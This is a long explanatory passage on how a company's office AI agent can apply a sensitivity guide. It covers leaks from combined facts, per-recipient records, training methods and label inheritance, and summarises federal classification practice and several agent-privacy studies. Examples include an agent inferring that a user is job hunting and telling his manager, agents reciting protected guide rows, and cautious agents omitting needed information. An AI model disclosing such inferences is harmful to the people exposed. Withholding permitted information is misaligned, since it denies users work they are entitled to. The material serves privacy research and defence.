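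His exception for compilers who add something of substance is important for AI agents. An expert who selects the relevant facts and comments on them meets that test, while a clerk who alphabetizes names does not. Even the order of items can be enough. In 1978, a court let the National Security Council withhold a list that included unclassified titles of its memoranda, because the dates and sequence would have shown how the government reacted to world events. An agent that searches the company's mail to write a briefing on the north plant is selecting and interpreting facts, so its briefing might need protection even under Quist's rule.

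### How weak clues add up

One of Quist's arguments is that because a single unclassified item does no damage, any number of them together must also do none. This assumes that the total damage is just the sum of each fact's effect, but individually harmless facts can reveal something sensitive when combined.

Suppose the supervisor starts with a 2% chance in mind that his plant will close, or odds of 1 to 49. Each clue multiplies those odds by how many times more likely that clue would be if the plant were closing than if it were staying open. Say the factor is 3 for the empty calendar, 4 for the lawyer's visit and 10 for the gas query. If the clues are otherwise unrelated, together they multiply the odds by 120. The odds become 120 to 49, which is a 71% chance.

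| What the supervisor has learned | Chance of closure, in his view |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| Empty calendar | 6% |
| Lawyer's visit | 8% |
| Gas query | 17% |
| Calendar and visit | 20% |
| Calendar and gas query | 38% |
| Visit and gas query | 45% |
| All three | 71% |

The factors are invented, but they show why someone who looks at each clue separately could reasonably leave all of them open. They also support Quist's practical advice, because if the agent never shares the gas query, the other two clues can't raise the supervisor's estimate above 20%.

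### Too many combinations to list

The federal requirement to name sensitive combinations in the guide works for a few known ones, but it fails as a general method because there are too many combinations to review. A table with 40 items contains 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs and 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 triples. At three minutes each, a manager working seven hours a day would need nearly six days for the pairs and about 14 weeks for the triples. A 41st item would add 40 pairs and 780 triples.

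Reviewing only pairs of facts might miss the plant closure, which becomes likely only after three clues are combined. Even a complete review would cover only the facts in the table, which has no row for boiler services. The supervisor may also have clues of his own, such as knowing that nobody has replaced a retiring foreman.

Some evidence suggests that agents make poor use of such a list anyway. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) built 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold one table of harmless data. In one scenario, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second has purchase records, and the third has insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can work out that a customer named John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for heart trouble. The scenarios also include harmless conclusions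 that require combining answers in the same way, so agents that refuse everything do badly.

Another model, Qwen3-32B, played the questioner and asked its questions one at a time. The researchers gave it a correct plan for reaching the answer, so the results are closer to a worst case than to ordinary use. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner learned none of the secret. The second is the percentage of harmless scenarios in which it got the full answer.

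| What the agents used | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own data only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Also a record of earlier questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also an estimate of what the questioner knows | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
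| List, shared records and a vote | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

The Qwen agents hardly distinguished sensitive conclusions from harmless ones when they had only their own data. The questioner got at least part of the secret in 68.9% of the sensitive scenarios and the full answer in 68.9% of the harmless ones. A list of sensitive combinations made little difference to any of the three models. Adding a record of earlier questions helped GPT-5 a great deal and barely reduced how often the questioner got harmless answers. The record did little for the two weaker models until they also had to estimate what the questioner already knew.

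That estimate came with an instruction to consider whether the questioner meant harm, so some of the improvement may come from general suspicion. This would also explain the lost answers in harmless scenarios. In the last row, the agents pooled their records and any one of them could block a reply. For Gemini, this stopped 6.7 percentage points fewer leaks than the estimate but preserved 16.8 points more harmless answers. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless scenarios, the estimate would be better only if a leak were more than about 2.5 times as harmful as a lost answer.

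### Asking what the recipient could work out

The manufacturer can name the conclusion it wants to protect, in this case that a site may close, so that it doesn't have to list every combination of facts that would reveal it. The agent should hold a draft if the recipient could infer the conclusion by combining the draft with what they already know, but not from what they already know alone. The second condition stops the agent from withholding things from people who already know the secret, such as the managing director.

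*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar definition for agents that combine results from several tools. A case counts if the conclusion is sensitive, no single tool result supports it, and some set of two or more results does. "Supports" here means making the conclusion highly likely, not strictly proving it, and models judge this for different sets of results using a written standard. The definition doesn't cover what the recipient already knows, so the manufacturer would have to add that.

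In one illustration, a user asks an agent to prepare his weekly expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in his calendar, a contact card showing that his guest recruits for a competitor, and a search for "non-compete validity". Although nobody has attacked the agent or tried to trick it, it concludes that he may be looking for another job and mentions this in the report, which goes to his manager.

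Qiao and colleagues wrote 1,000 such cases by working backwards. They chose a sensitive conclusion, split it into two to five fragments, and hid each fragment in a tool result that the agent also needed for its task. A manager can look for key pieces the same way, by starting from the closure and asking which ordinary records would reveal it. This is far less work than reviewing 9,880 triples, although she will miss any clue that doesn't occur to her.

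Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed an average of 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. With reasoning switched on, four of the models still disclosed it in 81.4% of their answers. Three protective prompts raised the combined score for completion and secrecy by an average of about 3.4 points out of 100. If completion stayed at 98%, disclosure would have fallen by only about two percentage points. Training worked better, gaining 16.2 points on a separate set of cases where prompts gained 5.0.

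These figures don't show how often agents do this in ordinary work, because language models wrote the cases and the researchers kept only those in which the fragments supported the conclusion. The agents also didn't know which conclusion they had to protect. The manufacturer's agent would know, so it should catch this kind of leak more easily, at least when the draft states the conclusion outright. But nobody stated the conclusion outright to the maintenance supervisor, and a check of Friday's message alone would have found only the clue about gas.

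### Keeping track of what each recipient knows

To catch a leak spread over several messages, the agent needs a record of what it has already told each person. Quist saw a similar problem with people when he considered a rule under which 100 different Confidential items would together count as Secret. He pointed out that someone cleared only for Confidential could pass that threshold by reading one report with 60 such items and another with 50. He thought such obstacles might keep the rule from being used generally. An agent can keep the record more easily because it can log its own messages automatically.

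*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an assistant can give away over many tasks. The researchers invented 10 people with an average of 147 personal facts each, such as income, health problems and legal troubles, and stored those facts in the assistant's memory. The assistant then wrote messages for each person in about 45 situations, such as applying to a loan officer for a bank loan. A fact might be necessary in one situation and inappropriate in another. GPT-5 labelled the facts from the same three viewpoints as in AgentCIScope, and the researchers used only the labels on which all three agreed.

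As the number of tasks rose from 1 to 40, the share of facts that GPT-5 had disclosed at least once in the wrong situation rose from 0.1% to 9.6%. For a person with 147 facts, nearly all of them inappropriate to share in some situation, that would mean about 14 had gone to the wrong recipient after 40 messages. The increase is partly built into the measure, which can only go up as tasks accumulate. When GPT-5 attempted every task five times, the share reached 25.1%, which Mireshghallah and colleagues see as a sign of arbitrary behaviour. If every fact had the same independent 9.6% chance of leaking in each round, about 40% would have leaked after five. The actual share was lower, so the leaks were partly random and partly repeated.

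Cautious models again left out more of what recipients needed. With five attempts per task, GPT-4o disclosed 14.8% of the facts inappropriately and passed on 44% of the necessary ones, while Qwen-3 32B disclosed 69.1% and passed on 58%. Privacy prompts made models tend to share everything or nothing. Training may help here too. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model had disclosed about 26% of such facts inappropriately after 48 tasks, and that additional training kept the figure below 5%.

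CIMemories counts facts that were already inappropriate to share by themselves, so it doesn't test whether an assistant can spot when harmless facts together reveal a secret. Its leaks also go to many different recipients, such as a landlord and a doctor, who are unlikely to share what they learn with each other. The people at the north plant are more likely to do so because they have lunch together.

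### Three rules for the plant closure

The manufacturer could protect the plan with a rule on a single item, a rule on the conclusion, or a rule on the conclusion backed by a record. The table shows which rules would keep staff at the north plant from thinking closure is more likely than not, assuming the agent applies each rule correctly.

| Rule | All three facts in one summary | One fact at a time to one person | One fact each to three colleagues |
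|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Fails | Fails | Fails if they talk |
| Always restrict queries about ending contracts | Works | Works | Works |
| Check each draft against the conclusion | Works | Fails | Fails if they talk |
| Check each draft and keep a record per person | Works | Works | Fails if they talk |

Restricting the gas query works best in this case because it is the strongest clue. The drawback is that everyone outside purchasing and accounts, at both plants, must always ask purchasing about the end of a supplier's contract. If that happens ten times a month, purchasing handles 120 referrals a year to protect one plan. The rule also fails if the manager picks the wrong key piece, or if there is another strong clue she hadn't thought of.

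A check on the conclusion can catch clues that nobody foresaw, but it raises false alarms. The agent writes about 3,000 drafts a day. If the check wrongly stopped 1% of them, the managing director would have 30 harmless messages a day to approve. Patil and colleagues' defence, which estimates the questioner's knowledge, reduced harmless answers by 2 to 13 percentage points, although ordinary office drafts should be easier to judge than their scenarios. The company could run the check only on drafts that use purchasing mail, managers' travel or site calendars. At 100 such drafts a day, a 1% error rate would mean one false alarm a day.

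The record also creates problems. A log of who has received which clues to the closure is itself a compilation that reveals the closure, so only the managing director and the checking software should have access to it. Keeping the log means monitoring employees, some of whom will object. It also omits what they learn from each other.

Refusals can also reveal the secret, just as a change in the open statement would. This can happen if the agent answers questions about the south plant's gas contract but refers the same questions about the north plant's to the managing director. A restriction that always applies to both plants avoids this problem, which is another reason to prefer it where a key piece exists.

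The manufacturer should therefore add a row that restricts queries about ending any supplier's contract to purchasing and accounts. It should also extend the closure row to cover "any message from which the recipient could work this out", and have the agent check summaries and briefings against that row, because they combine the most facts. A record for each person is worth keeping only for secrets in the Held category that have no single key piece, and the company should delete it once the secret is out.

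## Teaching the guide to the agent

The manufacturer now has a table of items, recipients and reasons, and a rule against messages that would reveal a site closure. The agent still has to apply both in 3,000 drafts a day. Federal agencies face the same problem each time an official signs a guide, because a guide that meets every requirement can still go unused.

### How agencies teach people

In fiscal 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office inspected five agencies. One had a guide that complied with the rules, but none of the employees the inspectors interviewed knew it existed. They may rarely have needed it, since the agency's four officials with original classification authority hadn't made a decision in nearly 15 years. An office agent is in the same position as those employees if someone saves the guide in a shared folder and never tells the agent to open it.

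The inspectors also found that agencies had merged several subjects into one training module to save employees' time, and that some of these modules lacked required content. One agency's course on derivative classification left out part of the material on what people may not classify. Staff who take such a course learn how to protect information but not when to leave it unclassified, which probably adds to over-classification.

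Another agency taught original and derivative classification in a single course, which the office thinks might confuse inexperienced staff. A clerk who has just learned the damage test may start applying it herself when she should be looking up the row in the guide. The manufacturer could cause the same confusion by giving its agent both the rows and the tests managers use to add new ones. The agent needs the reasons attached to each row, but the tests belong in a separate document for managers.

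Only one of the agencies routinely removed people's access to classified systems when they missed their training. An agent can also go untrained, for example when a technician installs a second one and forgets to give it the guide. The manufacturer could have its software block any agent from starting until it has loaded the current version.

### Tools for finding the right row

Agencies also use software to help people mark documents. The oversight office recommends building a marking tool into classified email. The tool offers ready-made entries for each level and source and helps the writer mark the message correctly. This should prevent many formal mistakes. Inspectors found errors in 34% of the 161 documents they examined in fiscal 2024. The most common was a missing list of sources, which software can easily detect. Software is less helpful to a writer who doesn't know which row of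 the guide applies.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, tried to make the rows in its classification guides easier to find. It had 65 guides in various stages of completion, and some contradicted each other. An analyst had to pick a guide, open it and search for a keyword. If nothing came up, she tried another word or another guide, and if the file wasn't searchable, she read every row. According to Defense One (2023), the agency's leaders realised that the guides were making it nearly impossible to classify anything properly.

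The agency merged them into one guide in five months, cutting about 3,000 rows to 558. It then planned an online version in which analysts could search and filter the rows, and email the classification office if they found nothing. More than 30 people spent a total of over 2,000 hours on the merger, or about three and a half hours per remaining row. A company with a few dozen rows has a much smaller job, but should expect to spend far longer agreeing on each row than a manager spends signing it.

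The agency's staff told the Public Interest Declassification Board that, by 2025, tagging the rows had improved the search (*Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025*, 2026). Tags could also help an office agent. If the closure row were tagged "severance" and "redundancy", the agent could find it by searching for either word.

Since January 2025, the Department of Defense has required spreadsheet copies of guides, a first step towards software that reads guides directly. Authors must include the tables on compilation and any thresholds as well as the main rows, and send the copy to the department's technical library. The department expects to issue more instructions as the technology develops. A spreadsheet makes the rows easy to load into a program, but it doesn't make vague rows any clearer.

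### Three ways to teach an agent

The manufacturer could put the whole guide in the agent's instructions, have software look up the relevant rows during each task, or train a model on cases that people have labelled with the right decision.

| | Whole guide in the instructions | Looking up rows | Training on labelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The model reads every row before each task | Software searches the guide and shows the model the rows that match | Training adjusts the model until its decisions match the labels |
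| Main cost | Reading all the rows every time | Building and testing the search | Collecting cases and running the training |
| Changing a row | Edit the text | Edit the table and its tags | Relabel the cases and train again |
| Typical failure | The model overlooks or misapplies a row | The search misses the row | The model keeps applying an old or mistaken rule |

Reading every row of a short guide is cheap. Suppose a row and its statements take up 130 tokens, the word fragments that model developers charge for, and reading a million tokens costs $2. Reading 40 rows for each of 3,000 drafts a day would then add about $31 a day. A guide with 558 rows, like the geospatial agency's, would add about $435, while looking up five rows for each draft would cost about $4. The manufacturer can therefore start with the whole guide in the instructions and add a search if the guide grows to hundreds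 of rows.

The software should search the guide using the material the agent is about to send, because the request alone may not show that a protected item is involved. If a union representative asks for Friday's agenda, nothing in the request suggests a plant closure, and the word "severance" appears only in the agenda. The search will still miss some rows. If 300 drafts a day involve a protected item and the search misses the row in 5% of them, the agent will write 15 drafts a day without the rule it needs.

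The geospatial agency's analysts can contact an office when a search finds nothing. An office agent can't ask every time, because most of its drafts are about lunch plans and meeting rooms, which no row covers. It has to judge which unmatched drafts are worth asking about. No published test seems to measure how well agents look up rows in a guide, so the manufacturer would have to test both the search and the judgement on its own mail.

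Training is a poor way to teach an agent the company's own rows. The company may change its decision to let payroll see sick-leave dates next year, and it can edit a table in a minute. Training may be more useful for teaching the judgement an agent needs when no row applies.

### Learning from people's judgements

To teach that judgement, Tamber, Puri and colleagues paid 599 people to assess messages drafted by AI agents (*PrivacyAlign*, 2026). Three language models generated the 1,350 scenarios, each with a user's request, the results of the agent's searches, and two possible messages. The researchers kept only scenarios in which all three models agreed that at least one message leaked something. Participants marked what each message leaked or omitted, chose the better one and explained their choice. They didn't see the full search results, so they noticed omissions mostly when the other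 message included the missing detail.

The researchers then trained small models by reinforcement learning. For each request, the model wrote four messages, and a judge scored them by comparing them in pairs. The judge was an unchanging copy of the same small model, but it could read the participants' marks and explanations for the two original messages. Without those notes, its verdicts were close to chance, and training on those verdicts made the model worse. Very short messages lost points, because the model could otherwise have avoided leaks by writing almost nothing.

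Tamber and colleagues compared this method with two others. One, developed by Lan and colleagues, checks a message for listed words that it should include or leave out. The other uses a separate reward model trained on the participants' preferences and leak marks but not their omission marks. The table gives results on 200 test scenarios for a Nemotron model with 4 billion parameters and for GPT-5.5, which the researchers didn't train.

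| Model | Leaked something | Omitted something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron, trained with word lists | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Nemotron, trained with the reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Nemotron, trained with the judge and notes | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5, with a privacy instruction | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |

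The judge with notes halved the leaks and slightly reduced omissions. Compared with the judge, the reward model prevented just 0.8 more leaks per 100 messages and caused 11.2 more omissions, so it would be preferable only if a leak were more than about 14 times as harmful as an omission. One would expect extra omissions when graders ignore wrong refusals, and Tamber and colleagues had left omissions out of the reward model's training because participants marked too few of them to give a reliable signal.

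The judge may also have done better because it had rulings on the case it was scoring, while the reward model had to generalise from other cases. The judge also had the omission marks and the written reasons, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Even the best small model made at least one mistake in two-thirds of its messages, while GPT-5.5 did far better with no extra training. The comparison may slightly overstate GPT-5.5's advantage, because it was also one of the two models that scored the test. But a company choosing between a small model trained for privacy and a much stronger general model should probably choose the stronger one.

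The privacy instruction reduced GPT-5.5's leaks by more than a third without increasing omissions. Staab and colleagues found much smaller effects from a basic instruction, though with other models and a different test. The privacy instruction also cut Claude Opus 4.7's leaks from 34.1% to 22.8%, but omissions rose from 10.8% to 16.5%. That trade is worthwhile if a leak is more than half as harmful as an omission. The small Qwen3-4B model hardly changed. Instructions therefore seem to work only with capable models, which favours putting the guide in a strong agent's instructions.

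The participants' judgements reflect what English speakers from more than 20 countries find appropriate on average. A model can learn from them that a diagnosis doesn't belong in a message about shifts, but it can't learn from them the choices specific to this company.

### Getting the category right and the row wrong

A company could instead train a separate model to recognise sensitive documents before the agent sends them. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) describes TorchSight, a free system that runs on the user's own computer and sorts documents into seven categories, such as medical, financial and safe, and 51 subcategories, such as prescriptions and bank accounts. Dobrovolskyi fine-tuned a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, training it further for this one task on 78,358 examples, more than half of which GPT-4 had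 written.

| Model | Right category | Right subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 95.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 86.3% | 19.0% |
| Four commercial models | 75.4% to 79.9% | 11.6% to 23.0% |

The largest practical difference was in false alarms. The fine-tuned model flagged 2% of the harmless documents as sensitive, while the commercial models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, flagged 22% to 63%. At those rates, the fine-tuned model would raise 196 false alarms among the 9,800 harmless items in the earlier office example, and the commercial model with the lowest rate would raise more than 2,100.

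But Dobrovolskyi created both the training examples and the 1,000 test documents, so the test may suit his model. On 500 documents from public collections, its lead over the best commercial model shrank from about 15 percentage points to 7. The commercial models also date from 2025 and hadn't been trained on his categories. The untuned Qwen hadn't been either, yet it oddly beat all four of them in the main test. This suggests that the scores depend heavily on how a model interprets the categories, and a better prompt might have closed some of the gap.

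The second column matters more than the first because a row in a sensitivity guide is closer to a subcategory than to a category. "Medical", for example, covers both the machinist's sick-leave dates, which payroll may have, and his diagnosis, which payroll may not have. Even after fine-tuning, the model chose the wrong subcategory more than half the time, and GPT-5 often made up subcategories. Inventing a row is worse than finding none, since the agent may then apply a rule that nobody approved. The manufacturer can guard against this by numbering its rows and having software reject any decision that doesn't cite an existing number.

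Fine-tuning also made the model worse at recognising medical transcriptions. The untuned model recognised all 100 in the public collections, but the fine-tuned one recognised only 82 and labelled the other 18 as personal information. That mistake is harmless if the agent protects both categories in the same way, but in the manufacturer's office it could send a diagnosis to payroll. Anyone who trains such a model should therefore check that it can still make the distinctions it made before.

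### Definitions and difficult examples

Labelled cases can also go into the instructions as worked examples, with no training. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested this on the deliberative process privilege, which lets US agencies withhold internal opinions and advice that officials wrote before a decision. The test used 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents. Legal reviewers had marked 1,291 of them as deliberative regardless of context. Because governments often can't send unreviewed documents to an outside company, the researchers tested a small model on their own hardware, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, and compared it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

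Recall is the share of deliberative sentences that a model caught, and precision is the share of its flags that were right.

| Instructions | Qwen recall | Qwen precision | Gemini recall | Gemini precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.458 | 0.708 | 0.808 | 0.554 |
| Five random examples | 0.603 | 0.580 | 0.654 | 0.581 |
| Five examples of past mistakes | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.637 | 0.652 |
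| Definition, applied in steps | 0.746 | 0.542 | 0.778 | 0.507 |
| Definition, steps and past mistakes | 0.800 | 0.542 | 0.760 | 0.558 |

The definition made Qwen consider whether the decision was still open and whether the sentence expressed an opinion before it answered. With the definition and the examples of past mistakes, Qwen caught about 440 more deliberative sentences than with the question alone, but also raised about 630 more false alarms. The longer instructions are worthwhile if a missed sentence is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a false alarm.

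Qwen learned more from examples it had previously got wrong than from random ones, which supports Mowshowitz's complaint about easy examples in OpenAI's rules. The manufacturer could collect its agent's mistakes and attach one or two to the relevant row. It should test them first, because every kind of example lowered Gemini's recall. Gemini seems to have recognized privileged material well enough without examples, and adding them may have narrowed what it treated as privileged.

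In an earlier study by Branting and colleagues, a classifier trained from BERT, a much older and smaller language model, remained competitive, with a recall of 0.71 and a precision of 0.73. Qwen's best version caught about 116 more deliberative sentences than BERT but raised about 530 more false alarms, so BERT would be the better choice unless a miss were more than 4.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. However, BERT had trained on sentences by the same writers as the test sentences, often from the same documents. On the hardest batch of documents, BERT's recall fell to 0.57, while Qwen's stayed at about 0.75.

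Each model also judged single sentences without the rest of the document, which in some cases makes the task harder than a real review. For example, "We should wait until July" might be advice about a law or about a picnic.

### Software that reviews old cables

The State Department, which must review diplomatic cables after 25 years and decide which to keep classified, ran the largest public trial of training on past decisions. Jeffery Charlston, who runs the review programme, describes the trial in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). Data scientists trained software on human decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on cables from 1997 that people had already reviewed. The software agreed with the human reviewers on 99.29% of the cables it recommended releasing and 81.43% of those it recommended keeping classified.

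The staff then retrained it on a fresh sample of cables from 1998, because some subjects had become more or less sensitive and new ones had appeared. It sorted that year's 121,536 cables in 20 minutes:

| Recommendation | Cables |
|---|---|
| Release | 72,891 |
| Keep classified | 1,427 |
| Undecided | 47,218 |

People review the undecided cables and confirm the other recommendations, which are sometimes wrong. If the 1997 error rates also held for 1998, about 520 of the cables recommended for release should have stayed classified, and about 265 of those recommended for continued classification could have been released.

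An overall accuracy figure would hide this. Eric Stein, a senior State Department official, said at an event reported by Federal News Network that the model was 97% as accurate as humans. But the software decided 74,318 cables, and by the same arithmetic only about 1,680 of them needed protection. A program that released every cable would be right about 97.7% of the time. The manufacturer should ask any vendor for separate error rates on sensitive and harmless items.

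The software did reduce labour, by over 60% according to Charlston, even counting the data scientists' time. In its *AI Pilot Results* (2024), the State Department reported that the software had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number that people had to read by 80%. It also said that decisions had become more consistent, but gave no new error rates. Cables are an easy case because they share a standard format and come with years of past decisions, which a company writing its first guide doesn't have.

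Other agencies have published less. In 2025 the CIA demonstrated several tools to the Public Interest Declassification Board, and a research laboratory working on declassification told the board that it was testing models on real records. The board's report includes no accuracy figures for the tools or the models. A demonstration can show that a tool runs and that its users like it, but measuring accuracy requires counting the tool's mistakes on records that the presenters didn't choose.

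### When the guide gives away the secret

The guide reveals what the manufacturer wants to protect, no matter how the manufacturer teaches it to the agent. The Department of Defense keeps even unclassified guides from the public and takes further precautions with the most sensitive ones. If a guide's title would reveal a secret programme, the department can list it under a harmless short title. An official can also keep a guide out of the shared repository if she considers it too sensitive for automatic distribution.

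An office agent is harder to guard than a repository, because anyone who can message it can ask what it isn't allowed to discuss. If its instructions include the guide, the agent may recite the rows. The manufacturer can tell it not to, but GPT-5.5 still leaked something in one in seven test scenarios after being told to protect privacy. It's safer to assume that employees will eventually read anything in the agent's instructions.

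Adding the closure row at the wrong time could reveal the secret, even though the row doesn't name a plant or confirm a plan. If it first appears in March, an employee who saw February's version of the guide will wonder why it was added. The company should include such rows from the start, or update the guide on fixed dates so that a new row doesn't coincide with a new secret.

The reason for a row can reveal more than the row itself. The manufacturer restricts queries about ending any supplier's contract because they might reveal a closure. If the agent repeats that reason to the maintenance supervisor, the supervisor learns which clue to look for. The row could give a different true reason, for example that suppliers would use the information in negotiations. The link to closures would then go in a second table that only the managing director and the software that checks drafts can read.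 When a draft matches that table, the software tells the agent to ask for approval but doesn't include the reason.

Looking up rows makes this separation possible, whereas an agent with the whole guide in its instructions has everything in one place. Training leaves the agent no text to recite, but employees could still infer some rules from its refusals, and managers can't directly read what a trained model has learned.

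Secrecy also prevents people from following or challenging a guide, as federal agencies know well. The payroll clerk should know that she may ask for sick-leave dates, and the machinist should know who can see his. The manufacturer could print the main table in the staff handbook and keep only the second table secret.

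## Labelling what the agent writes from protected sources

The manufacturer's agent mostly writes new text, such as a weekly update drawn from rotas, contracts and mail. Colleagues and other agents then reuse that text without seeing where its facts came from. A label on the update could show them how to handle it, but something must first choose the label. Federal staff make the same choice whenever they write a document from classified sources.

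### How a contractor marks a memo

The procedure for derivative classification comes from a federal regulation, 32 CFR 2001.22, which appears online in eCFR's *Identification and Markings*. Suppose a contractor writes a memo about the radar with three short paragraphs:

- (U) The radar will begin live testing this year.
- (S) The first test will take place on 4 March.
- (C) The spare transmitter fails after about 200 hours.

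He takes the test date from the radar's classification guide, which keeps it Secret until the test or 1 June 2030, whichever is sooner. The failure rate comes from a reliability report that is Confidential until 10 October 2040. He then adds these markings:

| Marking | Rule | In the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Classified By | Name the person who applies the markings | The contractor |
| Derived From | Name the source or guide and its date, or write "Multiple Sources" and attach a list | Multiple Sources, with the guide and the report on the list |
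| Each portion | Carry over the level from the source or guide | (U), (S) and (C) |
| Whole document | Use the highest level of any portion | Secret |
| Declassify On | Use the longest duration of any source | 10 October 2040 |
| Reason | Leave it out, because it stays with the original decision | None |

A portion is usually a paragraph, and it keeps its own level whatever surrounds it, so someone who needs only the memo's first paragraph can reuse it in an unclassified document. The markings on the whole memo are much cruder, making it Secret until 2040, a combination that neither source has, although nothing in it will still be Secret after June 2030. If a source has no end date, the contractor must count 25 years from the date of that source, which also errs towards protection. However, the Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* (2012), the military's marking manual,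 allows restrictive distribution markings only where they are clearly warranted.

Email and databases have their own rules. An email reply must carry the overall marking of the whole string of messages and attachments, so a reply that says only "Thanks, see you at three" can be marked Secret overall even though its own portion is marked (U). When a database can't determine the level of a search result, the result gets the highest level in the database. It must also carry a warning that some of the content may belong at a lower level, and nobody may use it as a source for marking other documents.

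### Marking errors and over-classification

The Information Security Oversight Office found errors in 34% of its fiscal 2024 sample, including missing source lists, wrong durations, and faulty "Classified By" or "Derived From" lines. These errors don't show that the writer protected too much, since a memo without a source list may still be rightly Secret. Correct markings don't rule out over-classification either, because the memo may contain nothing that needs protection. The inspectors also look for documents classified at too high or too low a level, but the office doesn't report those separately, so the 34% can't be used as a rate of over-classification.

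The sample suits a comparison with AI agents because four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' classified information, so their classification work was mostly derivative. One of the five had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, most of which turned out to be email replies or forwards. The rule about whole strings of messages probably accounts for many of them.

Most of what an office agent writes is derivative in the same sense. A summary restates its sources, and a reply often repeats part of the message it answers. A forecast goes further by using figures from the sources to reach a conclusion that none of them contains, and combining those figures may reveal something new. The oversight office's notice on AI, ISOO (2026), requires agencies to follow existing orders and regulations when they handle classified information on AI systems, but it adds no separate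 rule for marking the text a model generates.

An agent should rarely leave out a source list, because software can log every file it opens. But an agent may open 20 files and use only six, so the log is not a source list in the federal sense. The main difficulty in labelling generated text is deciding whether the other 14 files should affect the label.

### How office software passes on labels

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out long tasks across Word, Outlook and other office programs, gives a new document the highest-priority label among its source files. In an example from Microsoft, a proposal based on a Highly Confidential financial analysis and a Confidential brief about competitors becomes Highly Confidential. This matches the federal rule for labelling a whole document, but Copilot Cowork doesn't add a portion mark to each passage, so a colleague who wants one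 harmless paragraph can't tell from the label whether it is safe to reuse.

Users can replace an inherited label, or remove it if their company doesn't make labels mandatory. This is a sensible way to fix a label that is too high, but if most labels people see are too high, they will probably start removing them without reading the text.

The same software can also set a label too low. Microsoft's notes on the wider Copilot product list several cases where no label passes from source to answer:

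- A label on a whole site or team doesn't extend to the items inside it. A summary of chat messages from a Confidential team shows no label.
- A label on a meeting invitation covers the text but not the date, time or recipients.
- Copilot's chat doesn't recognise labels on data that comes from outside through plug-ins.

The meeting rule would matter at the north plant. If the personnel manager labelled her invitation to the employment lawyer, the agenda would keep its label, but the agent's answer about who is meeting whom on Tuesday would not have one, and that information alone was enough to worry the maintenance supervisor.

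Some of the software's other rules are more cautious. An inherited label replaces a lower one that a person chose, but never a higher one. If the software can't apply the inherited label, for instance because the user has no right to use that label, it doesn't add the text. In separate guidance for people who build agents, Microsoft warns that without explicit rules on inheritance, each development team will decide for itself and their agents will label the same material differently.

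### Why labels creep upwards

Giving a summary the highest label among its sources works well when there are two sources, but with more sources it soon restricts almost everything. If each source independently has probability p of being restricted, a summary of n sources is unrestricted only when every source is open, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The share of summaries that inherit a restriction is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

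| Sources per summary | 2% of sources restricted | 5% of sources restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% |
| 20 | 33% | 64% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% |

If each summary draws on 20 sources, and each source has a 5% chance of being restricted, about 64% of summaries inherit a restriction, whatever they contain. Summaries also become sources. A monthly report that draws on five of them inherits a restriction more than 99% of the time. Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 paper, uses the term "label explosion" for the end state, where every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

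Restricted files tend to be stored together and concern the same subjects, so a summary's sources are not independent. If the 20 sources for a summary were always all restricted or all open, only 5% of summaries would inherit a restriction. Summaries will inherit restrictions more often when an agent searches the whole company's mail for each task than when it works in a single folder.

Labels that name permitted readers creep differently, by losing readers as the agent combines sources. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels of this kind, where text from two sources may go only to people who may read both. At the manufacturer, the machinist and payroll may see his sick-leave dates, while purchasing and accounts may see a negotiated price. If an update draws on both records, nobody is on both lists, so the agent can't send it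 to anyone.

The agent's memory makes the problem worse, because once an ordinary agent has read a restricted file, anything it writes later in the same conversation might reflect that file. Cautious software therefore labels all of it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how far a company could limit this labelling by dividing the work among several agents. Each simulated task consisted of up to 20 tool calls, some of which returned sensitive data. The researchers measured the share of calls that returned sensitive data or came after the agent had already received some.

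Giving the sensitive tools only to particular agents lowered this share in every arrangement they compared. Using more agents also lowered it, but the number of connections to monitor can grow quadratically. Five agents that all exchange messages have 10 connections, and 20 have 190. Sending everything through a central coordinator, a common design, raised the share by about 5 percentage points in one set of tasks with five working agents, because the coordinator picked up labels from the messages it passed on.

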